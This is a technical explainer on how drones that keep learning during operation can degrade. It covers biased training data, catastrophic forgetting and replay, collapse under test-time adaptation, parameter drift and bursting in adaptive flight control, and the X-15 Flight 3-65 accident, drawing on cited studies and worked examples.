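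Similar frames also make a model look safer than it is. Van Hecke and colleagues consider a drone that has 30 frames to notice an obstacle and uses a model that misses it in 5% of frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing all 30 would be about 10⁻³⁹. If each answer has an 80% chance of repeating the last one, the chance rises to about 0.2%. Testing a model on a thousand consecutive frames therefore provides much less evidence of its safety than testing it on a thousand separate encounters.

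### Routes and flying hours

Statisticians use the term preferential sampling when the choice of where to measure depends on the quantity being measured. *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling* (Vedensky, Parker and Holan, 2022) compares it with a long-standing problem in surveys, where a person's chance of being selected is related to the answer they would give. *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling* (Watson, 2020) describes sea temperatures recorded from tagged seals. The seals preferred cooler water, so simple estimates from their data were biased. A drone that tends to fly over open ground would collect similarly biased data about a landscape.

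Ecologists try to avoid this bias when they plan drone surveys. *Advancing Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) counted roe deer along randomly placed routes that covered all four compass directions. Routes that only followed or only crossed the contours of a hillside could have biased the count, because deer may prefer to walk along the contours.

When a drone adapts its route to what it detects, the bias returns. *Characterizing and Modeling AI-Driven Animal Ecology Studies at the Edge* (2024) describes drones that use an animal detector to follow a herd. If the detector responds too slowly or misses too many animals, the drone may lose sight of the herd, which ends the recording early. The data would then contain few of the scenes in which the detector does badly, which are the ones most needed for its next update. The drone in *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Individual Wildlife Re-Identification*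 (2026) detects zebras and then approaches to photograph them, so it never takes close-ups of the zebras it fails to detect.

Following an animal also has advantages. According to *kabr-tools* (2025), a drone that followed individual animals reduced the time they were out of sight by 14.7% compared with an observer on the ground, and recorded more changes of behaviour. Periodic scans of a whole group from the ground missed rare behaviours. An adaptive route can therefore improve the data for one purpose while making them less representative for another. None of these drone studies measured how much an adaptive route biases a model trained on the images, so the size of the effect outdoors is unknown.

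Most operators fly in daylight and avoid storms, so their drones collect little data at night or in bad weather. A regular route with gentle turns may also lack persistent excitation, meaning that the control inputs vary too little for the flight controller to learn accurately how the drone responds. In a fleet, each drone may record different conditions.

### Missing crashes and selected frames

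Safety measures keep some of the most useful examples out of the training data. In the forest flights of Ross and colleagues, the pilot could take over or force a landing before a crash, so the data contained only states he considered safe. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the system can learn a policy that stays within those states. A drone also has fewer near-misses to learn from as it improves.

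Software testing has the same problem. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) trains a model to find dangerous situations for drone traffic-management systems. The training data came from ordinary stress tests, and bias in that data limited how often the model tried rare events. The researchers shifted the model's choices towards a distribution that draws on expert knowledge, so the result partly depends on which events the experts think of.

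An operator who cannot label every image from a flight has to select some. Many systems choose the frames about which the model is least certain, as Scaleout does. This saves work, but it overrepresents ambiguous scenes and misses confident mistakes. If a detector confidently classifies a thin wire as sky, nobody will look at the frame. Automatic labelling also favours some kinds of data. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, observes that robots have learned best from their own experience where they can easily detect success. Early large-scale collection therefore concentrated on grasping, since a robot can detect whether it is holding something. A model that selects and labels its own frames may also train on wrong pseudo-labels.

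### When the average improves and the drone gets worse

Suppose a drone records 1,000 frames, of which 900 show meadow and 100 show forest. An update cuts the error rate on meadow by 2 percentage points and raises it on forest by 15. The change in the average error is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (+15) = −0.3 percentage points

The average error falls, so an automatic check that uses only the average will accept the update. But if the next mission is half forest, the average error rises by 6.5 points. The update raises the average error whenever forest makes up more than about 12% of the flying.

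The loop can continue if the new model performs badly among trees. The drone may then slow down, turn back or hand over to a pilot there, and only 50 of the next 1,000 frames may show forest. A test set from the same flights will have the same imbalance. *Physical AI* instead describes keeping a separate evaluation set, collected under conditions that never occur in training.

### Remedies and their costs

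Reweighting gives underrepresented frames more influence during training:

weight = share in the intended work / share in the recorded data

If the drone will spend half its time over each landscape, a forest frame gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and a meadow frame 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighting removes the imbalance but amplifies any peculiarities of the 100 forest frames, so one wrong label among them counts five times. The 1,000 weighted frames carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). The true figure is much lower if the forest frames are consecutive, because they then cover only about three seconds of flight.

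The operator also has to know how likely each kind of frame was to be recorded. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) estimates similar odds for monitoring sites from how the network changes over time, then gives more weight to the kinds of sites that were less likely to be chosen. In simulations, this greatly reduced the bias. A drone's flight log could support a similar calculation, since it records where the drone went and often why. But weighting can't correct for conditions the drone has never recorded, such as fog.

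Balanced storage reserves space in the replay memory for each condition, for example 100 frames each for meadow and forest, instead of keeping the latest frames. New meadow images then cannot replace forest images. However, a drone that has recorded 900 meadow frames must discard 800 of them, which may include the only picture of a rare obstacle. Someone must also decide which conditions get reserved space, and a scheme that separates meadow from forest may still fill both spaces with images from sunny afternoons.

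Only new flights can fill a complete gap in the data. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) describes surveys that combine fixed patterns with samples from different elevations or types of forest, and drones that replan their routes towards the most informative places. The two approaches conflict because a drone that always goes where it expects to learn most will sample the rest of the area thinly. *Analysis of Exploration vs. Exploitation in Adaptive Information Sampling* (2021) similarly distinguishes between covering the whole environment and choosing informative samples so that a robot can stop sooner.

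*Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (Jakkala, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for a near-shortest route after which the uncertainty of an estimated map stays below a chosen limit everywhere in the region. The method builds a statistical model from earlier information, works out which measurements would reduce the uncertainty at each place, and plans a route through enough of them to meet the limit. The guarantee holds only if the statistical model is right. It applies to maps of quantities such as temperature or water depth, whereas a camera model's errors over a forest are much harder to predict from one place to the next.

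Exploration uses battery charge and flying time that an operator could use for paid work, and it may take the drone into conditions it handles badly. Near-misses are the riskiest data to collect this way. The "training wheels" flights collected them fairly safely, at low speed and indoors, but the drone had to carry a trusted second sensor and keep it running throughout.

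## How do repeated updates degrade the drone's vision?

An update can worsen a drone's vision even when its recordings are varied and its sensors are good, because training changes parameters that its other abilities also depend on. Catastrophic forgetting is the main danger when people label the data. A model that labels its own data can also learn from its mistakes and make more of them.

### How learning snow can spoil summer

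Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training images. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, so each training step subtracts a small multiple of it:

θ ← θ − η · g_new

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and g_new for the gradient on the new images. The same step also changes the loss on the old images, by approximately

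change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If this sum is negative, the step that improves the model on the new images makes it worse on the old ones.

A model with two parameters and a step size of 0.01 might have a loss gradient of (2, −1) on snow images and (−1, 2) on summer images. One step on the snow images would lower the snow loss by about 0.05, but it would raise the summer loss by about 0.04 because the dot product of the two gradients is −4. The training software would not detect this increase because it calculates the loss only on snow images.

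Replay changes the direction of the step. If half of the images in each step come from summer, the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and both losses fall by about 0.005. The model keeps its ability on summer images, but it learns a tenth as much about snow per step.

### Forgetting in detectors trained on drone images

In *Learning on the Fly: Replay-Based Continual Object Perception for Indoor Drones*, Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026) measured how much replay a small drone detector needs. This is a different work from the Zurich paper with a similar title. They flew two piloted drones in circles around a laboratory and collected 14,400 video frames. A larger vision model labelled the frames, and people checked every frame and corrected about 200. The detector, YOLOv11-nano, then learned five classes one after another: three types of ground vehicle, then drones, then people.

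Without replay, the detector clearly forgot the earlier classes. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which old images to replay: at random, by how many objects the current detector missed in them, and by how much detection on them had worsened since the detector first learned them. In the table, the first number is the average precision over all five classes at the end of training, out of 100. The number in brackets is the average change on earlier classes after the detector learned later ones, so a negative value means forgetting.

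| Replay memory | Random images | Most missed objects | Largest deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.2 (−11.7) | 78.4 (−9.5) | 83.0 (−5.3) |
| 10% | 75.1 (−3.4) | 82.2 (−5.6) | 86.5 (−1.4) |
| 25% | 85.1 (+2.8) | 85.6 (+2.0) | 87.9 (+3.2) |
| 50% | 88.7 (+3.7) | 87.3 (+2.4) | 87.9 (+3.6) |

The choice of images matters a great deal when the memory is small, but hardly at all once it reaches 25%. Each result is an average of three runs, which varied widely for random choice at 5%.

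The researchers also made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the detector. In scenes with both people and drones, these areas were concentrated on the people, and the detector placed its boxes around the drones less accurately. The detector had learned the people class last, which may have contributed.

Seasons and weather, however, mostly change how familiar objects look, and an older experiment is closer to that problem. Qiao, Ramasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Robust Gate Detection under Dynamic Lighting*, trained a racing drone's gate detector on 6,760 images from a laboratory with five levels of lighting. Training on all the levels together gave an average precision of 0.79, while training on one level at a time, from bright to dark, gave 0.50. Adding a replay memory of 200 images to the one-at-a-time training raised its score to between 0.62 and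 0.65, depending on the method. The detector learned each new level about equally well with or without replay, so most of the improvement came from retaining what it had learned from earlier levels.

The order of the lighting levels also mattered. An outdoor drone experiences both orders every day, as light increases at dawn and fades at dusk. When training went from dark to bright, random replay with ordinary labels scored 0.47, no better than training without replay. The best method, which stored the earlier model's answers alongside the correct labels, scored 0.56.

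### When nothing reinforces an old ability

A model can also forget a kind of object just because the new images don't include it. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a thermal-camera drone detector on three datasets in turn, the last of which contained almost only tiny, distant targets. After ordinary training on that last dataset, the detector had lost 90% of its performance on the first. Its ability to detect large targets fell almost to zero within the first pass through the new images.

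The parameters had barely changed direction during that last stage, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the old and new values, where 1 means the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the ability faded because the new images contained no large targets to reinforce it. If so, limiting how far parameters may move would not help much, because it doesn't replace the missing examples. A drone that spends months surveying from 100 metres could similarly lose its ability to recognise a nearby car.

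Nguyen and colleagues then added a replay memory of 300 images, balanced across four target sizes, which roughly halved the forgetting. Choosing images at random within each size group worked at least as well as a more elaborate selection method, which mildly supports the balanced storage described in the previous section. Each replay result comes from a single training run.

Engineers can also try to prevent forgetting without storing old images, though the evidence for this is weaker than for replay. They keep a frozen copy of the earlier model and penalise the new model when its outputs on new images differ from the copy's. In the gate experiment, this gave slightly lower average precision than ordinary training when the light went from bright to dark. The thermal detector kept 95% of its earlier performance with this method when it moved to its second dataset, but Nguyen and colleagues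 did not train a comparison model without it. The targets in the two datasets were also similar in size, so the detector may not have forgotten much even without the method.

### How far the indoor results carry outdoors

The same mechanism should operate outdoors, because the gradient calculation is the same for snow as for laboratory lamps. Choosing replay images carefully probably also helps outdoors when memory is small. The percentages do not apply outdoors, because the drones of Nae and colleagues circled one room, where 5% of the frames may show nearly everything. If a drone kept 5% of the frames from a year of outdoor flights, it could easily miss the only foggy morning.

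The researchers also took the detector with 5% replay outdoors, where it followed a person and another drone. They present these flights as examples and report no accuracy figures for them. They warn that the few remaining labelling errors may accumulate as the detector learns more classes.

### Adapting without any labels

Replay needs labels for the new images as well as the old ones, and a drone in flight rarely has them. Test-time adaptation tries to do without. Its most common training signal is entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is:

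H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A prediction of 60% "branch" and 40% "sky" has an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Entropy minimization makes the model's predictions more confident. This helps if the most probable class is correct, but the formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so minimizing entropy can equally make the model more confident in a mistake.

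Many methods restrict their changes to normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network:

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + b

μ and σ are the average and spread of the signal x, and γ and b are learned parameters. A fixed model normally uses the μ and σ from its training data. The simplest adaptation recalculates them from each new batch of images, which can compensate for some changes in the picture without any training. A widely used method called TENT also does this, and adjusts γ and b by entropy minimization. Both methods depend on a varied batch, because if all the images show one field, μ and σ describe only that field.

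A third approach uses two copies of the model. The teacher supplies pseudo-labels and the student trains on them. After each update, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

With the common setting β = 0.999, a single bad update hardly affects the teacher. But after n updates, the original model's share of the teacher is only βⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A drone that updates once a second would reach 10,000 updates in under three hours.

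### How mistakes reinforce themselves

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether slow averaging prevents errors from building up. They used photographs from ImageNet-C with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, all at the strongest level. They ran through the sequence of damage types 20 times instead of the usual once, and also used a long stream of continually changing damage. In both tests, they compared a slowly averaged teacher with one whose parameters never changed, while the student kept learning.

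They first removed all other safeguards and used two simple training signals. One trained the student to match the teacher's outputs on altered versions of an image. The other, the contrastive signal, made the model's internal descriptions similar for two versions of the same image and dissimilar for different images. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

| Training signal | Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes | Continually changing stream |
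|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted model) | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Agreement | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Agreement | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The later decline barely shows in a single pass. When the teacher is a running average of the student, wrong pseudo-labels alter the student, which alters the teacher, which then produces worse pseudo-labels. A fixed teacher also makes mistakes, but they do not get worse with each round.

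Sójka and colleagues then tested four complete published methods, which have their own safeguards. With averaged teachers, the methods did worse than the unadapted model by at least one percentage point in 21 of 40 long tests. With fixed teachers, this happened in three.

A fixed teacher can also limit how well the student adapts. Over 20 passes, the CoTTA method scored 52.8% with its usual averaged teacher and only 35.4% with a fixed one. Over 100 passes, however, even a version of CoTTA with a more slowly averaged teacher fell well below the fixed-teacher version. The fixed teacher is therefore the better choice for an operator who doesn't know how long the drone will go without a check, even though it may adapt less well for a while.

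Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, give a mathematical account of model collapse, the state in which a model predicts only a few classes. They studied vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Damage to the pictures makes the model's internal descriptions of them more alike, which can put the same class in the lead for every picture in a batch. Once that happens,

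average probability of the leading class ≥ e^(−H)

where H is now the average entropy over the batch. At H = 0.5, the class has an average probability of at least 61%, and at H = 0.1 at least 90%. The lower the entropy gets, the closer the model comes to predicting that class every time. Real fog might trigger this if it makes different views look alike, but their tests used standard image benchmarks.

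### Resetting the model

A reset puts saved parameters back into the model and erases the errors it has accumulated. It also erases whatever the model has usefully learned, so its timing matters. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, trigger resets with a measure of how concentrated the predictions are:

C = Σ p̂_c · log p̂_c

Here p̂_c is the share of class c in an average prediction for the batch. With four equally common classes, C is −1.39. If one class has 97% and the others 1% each, C rises to −0.17. When C exceeds its running average, the software resets layers of the model, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The further C exceeds the average, the more layers it resets. Another rule pulls important parameters back towards values learned earlier.

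On the hardest version of a long stream of gradually changing damage, the unadapted model scored 1.3%. ROID, a strong adaptation method, scored 12.5%, or 15.4% with complete resets at fixed intervals. The full system of Lim and colleagues scored 22.2%. They also removed parts of the system one at a time on a single stream where the full version scored 21.4%. Fixed reset timing lowered the score to 17.2%, and resetting every layer lowered it to 16.0%.

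Partial resets also helped when conditions returned. Over 20 cycles through the same four kinds of damage, accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first cycle to 43.0% on the last. With complete resets at fixed intervals, it started and ended near 36%. This is a reason for a drone that meets snow every winter to keep some of what it has learned.

The hardest stream is still unsafe to fly in, since 22.2% accuracy means the model misclassifies almost four in five images, although it had about a thousand classes to choose from. A drone's predictions may also be concentrated for good reason, for example when it flies into a forest and sees mostly trees. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and could even help, but they were classifying separate photographs. A reset in flight could change how the drone sees an obstacle it is already avoiding.

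### Why a shorter test found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no collapse when they ran three methods through 256 consecutive batches of small damaged photographs without a reset. Each kind of damage lasted for 32 batches, and two kinds appeared twice. TENT's accuracy on one of these, random noise, rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second.

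Stream length is the most likely reason for the different result. Lim and colleagues used a stream of about 110,000 batches, more than 400 times as many. Sójka and colleagues also tested TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the collection of damaged photographs that Guha Majumdar and Saha used, and in both studies the unadapted model scored about 56.5% at the strongest level of damage. After 20 passes through the collection, or roughly 47,000 batches if each pass used every image, TENT's average accuracy was 20.1%. The batch sizes and the mix of damage also differed, so length may not explain all of the gap.

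The order and difficulty of the images also differed. Guha Majumdar and Saha showed each kind of image damage in a separate block, while in the hardest stream one kind faded out as another came in. Their model's starting accuracy was also far higher than the 1.3% on that stream, so its pseudo-labels contained fewer mistakes.

The method also matters. One of their three methods only recalculates μ and σ for each batch. It carries no learned changes from one batch to the next, so errors cannot accumulate. The same approach scored 79.1% in the 20-pass test by Sójka and colleagues.

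Adaptation may help less in bad weather than it does on average. Across 75 combinations of image damage and severity, the methods improved accuracy by an average of 12 to 13 percentage points. The gain was 26 to 28 points for noise but only about 5 for the weather group, which includes snow, frost and fog. Each method also made the model slightly worse in six or seven combinations, mostly light fog or small changes in brightness and contrast. A drone that adapts constantly might therefore lose a little accuracy on ordinary days but gain a modest amount in bad weather.

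### Changing fewer parameters, or none

Updating only a few parameters does not prevent collapse, though it makes the update easier to store and undo and leaves most of the tested model unchanged. TENT trains only γ and b in the normalization layers, and its accuracy still fell far below that of the unadapted model. Kang and Guo also trained only normalization parameters and saw entropy minimization cause collapse in nearly every model they tested.

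Some methods for aerial images avoid training the model during use. *UAV-OVO* (2026), which recognises human actions in drone video, keeps every parameter fixed and corrects the internal features when the camera points down more steeply. *AdaptFly* (2025) adjusts the input to an image-segmentation model instead of its parameters.

Training also takes time the drone may not have. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured the delay on a desktop graphics card. Methods that train during use took 2.4 to 4.9 times as long per batch as a normal prediction, while recalculating the normalization statistics added about 3%.

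They also tested what happens when adaptation stops early, as it might on a crop-inspection drone with a fixed energy budget. The software adapted for about 20 batches and then froze the model. With five of the six training methods, accuracy then fell to 0.1%, about what random guessing would give, because the models had not yet collected reliable normalization statistics to use on their own. The sixth method kept the original statistics and scored 32.2%. Switching off adaptation in flight is therefore not a safe fallback unless the software also restores a complete version of the model that engineers have tested.

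### Tests on aerial data

All the collapse experiments above used benchmarks of separate photographs, most of them with damage added by software. Aerial tests are rarer and cover narrower questions. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes object detection in drone images under adverse conditions as largely unexplored.

*APCoTTA* (2025) comes closest to the long photograph streams, but it uses laser scans taken from the air. An earlier method designed for such scans did well at first, but scored only about 32% on two kinds of noise late in the sequence, compared with 41.3% overall. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct areas. The study attributes the low scores to accumulating errors, although those kinds of noise may also be harder.

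Errors can also build up in video because a tracker searches for its target near the place where it last found it. If it drifts towards a neighbouring car, the next search starts in the wrong place. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift*, adapt a tracker during drone video that switches between visible and thermal cameras. Their software shifts the tracker's internal picture by a known distance and trains the tracker to report the same shift. Because the distance is known, this training needs no human labels. The software also trains the tracker to find the target's previous position from the current frame.

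The software skips the update when the tracker's response is spread over many places. Xiao and colleagues report better tracking than with existing adaptation methods, especially when the camera switches often. However, a tracker that has locked firmly onto the wrong car can pass their checks, because its response is concentrated, shifts correctly and agrees with its own previous position. The method also adapts to one recorded sequence at a time, so the results do not show what months of updates would do.

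### A worked example with thin branches

Suppose a detector misses 5% of thin branches. It treats each missed branch as sky and trains on that label, and each update multiplies the miss rate by 1.2. After ten updates, the rate is

5% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 31%

The drone at first missed one branch in 20 and now misses almost one in three. The factor of 1.2 is an assumption, and a real detector would not worsen by the same factor every time.

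Now suppose that each update also replays images with correct labels, and that this removes half of the excess over 5% that existed before the update. If m is the miss rate in percent,

new m = 1.2 · m − 0.5 · (m − 5)

The rate rises from 5% to 6%, then 6.7%, then 7.2%, and levels off near 8.3%. The detector still ends up worse than it began because each update adds new errors and the replay removes only some of the old ones.

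If replay removes a quarter of the excess instead of half, the miss rate levels off at 25%, and if it removes a fifth or less, the rate never levels off. For replay to help, the stored images also have to show thin branches, which were rare in the forest recordings of Ross and colleagues.

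## How do repeated updates degrade flight control?

Flight-control software can learn without pseudo-labels because a drone's sensors measure the motion that each command produces. It therefore largely avoids the loop in which wrong labels lead to more wrong labels. The main weakness of this approach is a lack of variety in the data. In steady flight, a drone repeats almost the same command for minutes, and many models predict the result of that command equally well. Updates can gradually replace a correct model with a wrong one, and the error may go unnoticed until the drone has to manoeuvre.

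### Predict, measure, correct

Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s through adaptive control, which adjusts a controller's parameters while it is operating. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces much of the early interest to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which flew in such a wide range of conditions that fixed settings worked in only a small part of it.

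The software predicts the drone's motion, measures the error and corrects the parameters. A very simple model of vertical flight is

predicted acceleration = a · u + b

where u is the throttle, from 0 to 1, a is the acceleration that full throttle adds, and b is an offset for anything else that pushes the drone up or down, such as wind. The accelerometer reading doesn't include gravity, so a hovering drone reads about 10 m/s² upwards, the amount needed to balance its weight. After each reading, the software calculates

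e = (a · u + b) − measured acceleration

a ← a − η · e · u

b ← b − η · e

Here e is the prediction error and η is a small step size. The update is the same gradient step that trains a vision model, applied to half the squared error. Each parameter changes in proportion to its multiplier in the prediction, which is u for a and 1 for b.

An early update rule from 1958, known as the MIT rule, could make an aircraft unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the error. Later researchers derived update rules from stability proofs. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) restates the standard result that a suitable update keeps both the tracking error and the parameter errors bounded if the model has the right form and nothing outside the model disturbs the aircraft. The tracking error also shrinks to zero if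 the signals used for learning stay bounded.

The theorem does not guarantee that the parameters become correct. A drone can follow its path perfectly with the wrong model, as long as the wrong model and the correct one give the same results along that path.

### What hovering leaves undetermined

Suppose the true values are a = 20 and b = 0. At hover, with u = 0.5, the acceleration is 20 × 0.5 + 0 = 10 m/s². A wrong model with a = 14 and b = 3 also gives 14 × 0.5 + 3 = 10 m/s², so hover data alone can't distinguish the two, however much the drone collects. If the drone climbs hard at u = 0.9, the true acceleration is 18 m/s², but the wrong model predicts 15.6 m/s².

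Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the usual definition:

k_a · I ≤ ∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k_b · I, with the integral running from t to t + T, for every t ≥ 0

The vector φ(τ) contains the quantities that multiply the parameters at time τ, in this case (u, 1). The product φφᵀ is the matrix of all products of its entries, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. T is the length of a time window, I is the identity matrix, and k_a and k_b are positive constants. The integral measures how much the predictions over T seconds would change if the parameters moved in a given direction. The lower bound requires a noticeable change in every direction, and the upper bound excludes signals that grow indefinitely.

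Hovering at u = 0.5 fails the condition because raising a by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. The integral in that direction is zero, however long the drone hovers. If the drone instead spends half of each window at u = 0.5 and half at 0.9, the condition holds with k_a at about 0.027 · T. If the throttle moves only between 0.48 and 0.52, k_a falls to about 0.0003 · T, roughly one eightieth as large. The condition still holds, but a little noise can overwhelm what the drone learns.

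The condition must also hold for every t, so a vigorous take-off helps only for windows that include it. The two hours of level flight that follow can fail the condition.

### How the parameters drift

Missing information does harm mainly because disturbances keep changing the parameters. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, control engineers realised around the early 1980s that neither the gradient rules nor the newer rules with stability proofs could reliably handle bounded disturbances or aircraft behaviour that the model left out.

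For example, a drone may start with the correct model, a = 20 and b = 0, and then meet a downdraught that accelerates it downwards at 1 m/s². Ordinary feedback raises the throttle from 0.50 to 0.55, which keeps the drone level. The accelerometer still reads 10 m/s², because thrust and wind together balance gravity, but the model now predicts 11. The right correction would lower only b, to −1, but the gradient update lowers both a and b, in the ratio 0.55 to 1.

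When the air becomes calm, the throttle returns to 0.50 and the update raises both parameters, a by 0.50 times as much as b. This nearly cancels the correction made during the downdraught, but if both corrections have time to finish, a ends up about 0.03 lower than before the downdraught and b about 0.015 higher. After about 230 downdraughts, the drone has the wrong model from the example above, a = 14 and b = 3, which still predicts calm hovering correctly.

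This is called parameter drift. In the example, the throttle varies slightly, but only to cancel the wind, so it rises and falls while the measured acceleration stays the same. A throttle with no effect would produce the same data, and if nothing interrupted the drift, a would approach 0 and b would approach 10.

The example assumes that feedback cancels each downdraught instantly. A real drone dips and recovers, and the recovery contains some correct information about the throttle, so its drift would probably be slower or stop earlier.

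Sensor noise can also cause drift. Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, point out that noise dominates the data from a well-regulated machine because the machine barely moves. The parameter estimates then wander at random, possibly over a large range.

### Why the instability comes suddenly

The controller uses the model to choose the throttle, so if the model underestimates a, every correction uses too much throttle. Suppose the controller calculates, several times a second, the throttle needed to remove 60% of any error in vertical speed. The table shows the effect as the model drifts from the correct one. A minus sign means the drone overshoots and moves the other way.

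| Estimated a | Estimated b | Actual acceleration when the controller wants 1 m/s² | Speed error left after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.0 m/s² | 40% |
| 14 | 3 | 1.4 m/s² | 14% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 m/s² | −20% |
| 6 | 7 | 3.3 m/s² | −100% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.0 m/s² | −140% |

The drift does no visible harm for a long time. At a = 14, the drone even corrects its speed faster than it did with the right model. But below a = 6, every correction makes the error larger. At a = 5, a speed error of 0.1 m/s grows to almost 3 m/s in ten corrections, unless the throttle reaches its limit first.

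The oscillation moves the throttle over a wide range, which gives the software informative data again. The estimates return towards their true values, the drone steadies, and the drift starts over. Engineers call these episodes bursting. A drone inspecting a bridge might not survive a burst that an aircraft could survive high above the ground.

At the rate in this example, *a* would reach 6 after about 780 downdraughts. At one downdraught a minute, that would take 13 hours of flight, far longer than a typical research flight. An experiment lasting a few minutes therefore gives little evidence of whether a method will burst.

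### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes Flight 3-65 as the only aerospace accident in which a crew member died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. On the first two aircraft, the pilot could select the gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded. The third had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that adjusted the gains automatically as the air pressure on the aircraft changed.

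On 15 November 1967, about a minute after an X-15 launched, an electric motor in an onboard experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft later drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later its adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The system drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

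In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr conclude that oscillations from the MH-96 adaptive system produced the structural loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that the system's design allowed an internal failure to interfere with the pilot's control. They blame the electrical disturbance for starting the accident, and criticise the cockpit display and the ground controllers, who continued the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. Switching off the MH-96 when Adams changed to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillations.

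Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain. They had considered the oscillation harmless by itself, but it became dangerous when combined with other failures (NASA, 2015).

The investigators describe a known problem at high gain, so the accident differs from the slow drift described above, in which a model goes wrong during steady flight. It still shows how quickly an automatic gain adjustment can destroy an aircraft once the corrections become too strong. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the adaptive controller planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket still borrows concepts from the X-15.

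### A small drone that updates at every control step

*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) uses a modern form of the same gradient update. Its control policy stays fixed after training in simulation, while a separate model of the disturbance changes in flight. This model adds together 25 randomly chosen wave patterns. At every control step, the software adjusts 75 coefficients for the patterns and one parameter for their scale, and passes all 76 values to the policy.

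In tests of the method on a Crazyflie quadrotor, turning on the updates reduced the average position error from 14.4 to 6.4 cm on a route that passed close above a box, from 10.8 to 8.8 cm in a varying wind, and from 15.2 to 6.7 cm with a hanging payload. The improvement was by far the smallest in wind, the most common disturbance outdoors.

Zhou and colleagues saw no bursting in their tests, but they do not prove that the system is stable, and they warn that bursting could happen if conditions change rapidly or the data don't determine the parameters well. They suggest deliberately collecting more varied data to reduce the risk. The warning matters because 76 parameters need far more varied data than the two in the throttle example, and each simulated test lasted only ten seconds. Freezing the policy does not prevent bursting, because the policy acts on whatever parameters the disturbance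 model supplies.

### Recognising a wind instead of relearning it

Xing and colleagues reduce the need for constant relearning by using z, their short code for hidden conditions, to recognise a familiar wind. A network called the encoder calculates the 12 numbers in z from the last 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds of flight, because a single step usually contains too little evidence to identify a wind.

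The encoder is never given the wind direction. During training, a single code z must account for the prediction errors at many moments from the same stretch of flight, so it has to represent something those moments share. In simulation, the codes formed separate clusters for different wind directions and strengths.

This is why the real drone recovered from a familiar wind in about 1 second, compared with about 5 seconds for Pan and colleagues' method. The researchers counted the drone as recovered once its tracking error on a figure-eight path returned to the range seen before the wind changed and stayed there.

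The system recognises only conditions similar to those in its stored data. When the researchers cut a propeller, it had to learn the new behaviour from flight data. The tracking error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm within two rounds of updates, and later to 12 cm. The fall from about 41 cm to about 9 cm in intermittent wind, reported earlier, also came from rounds of updates.

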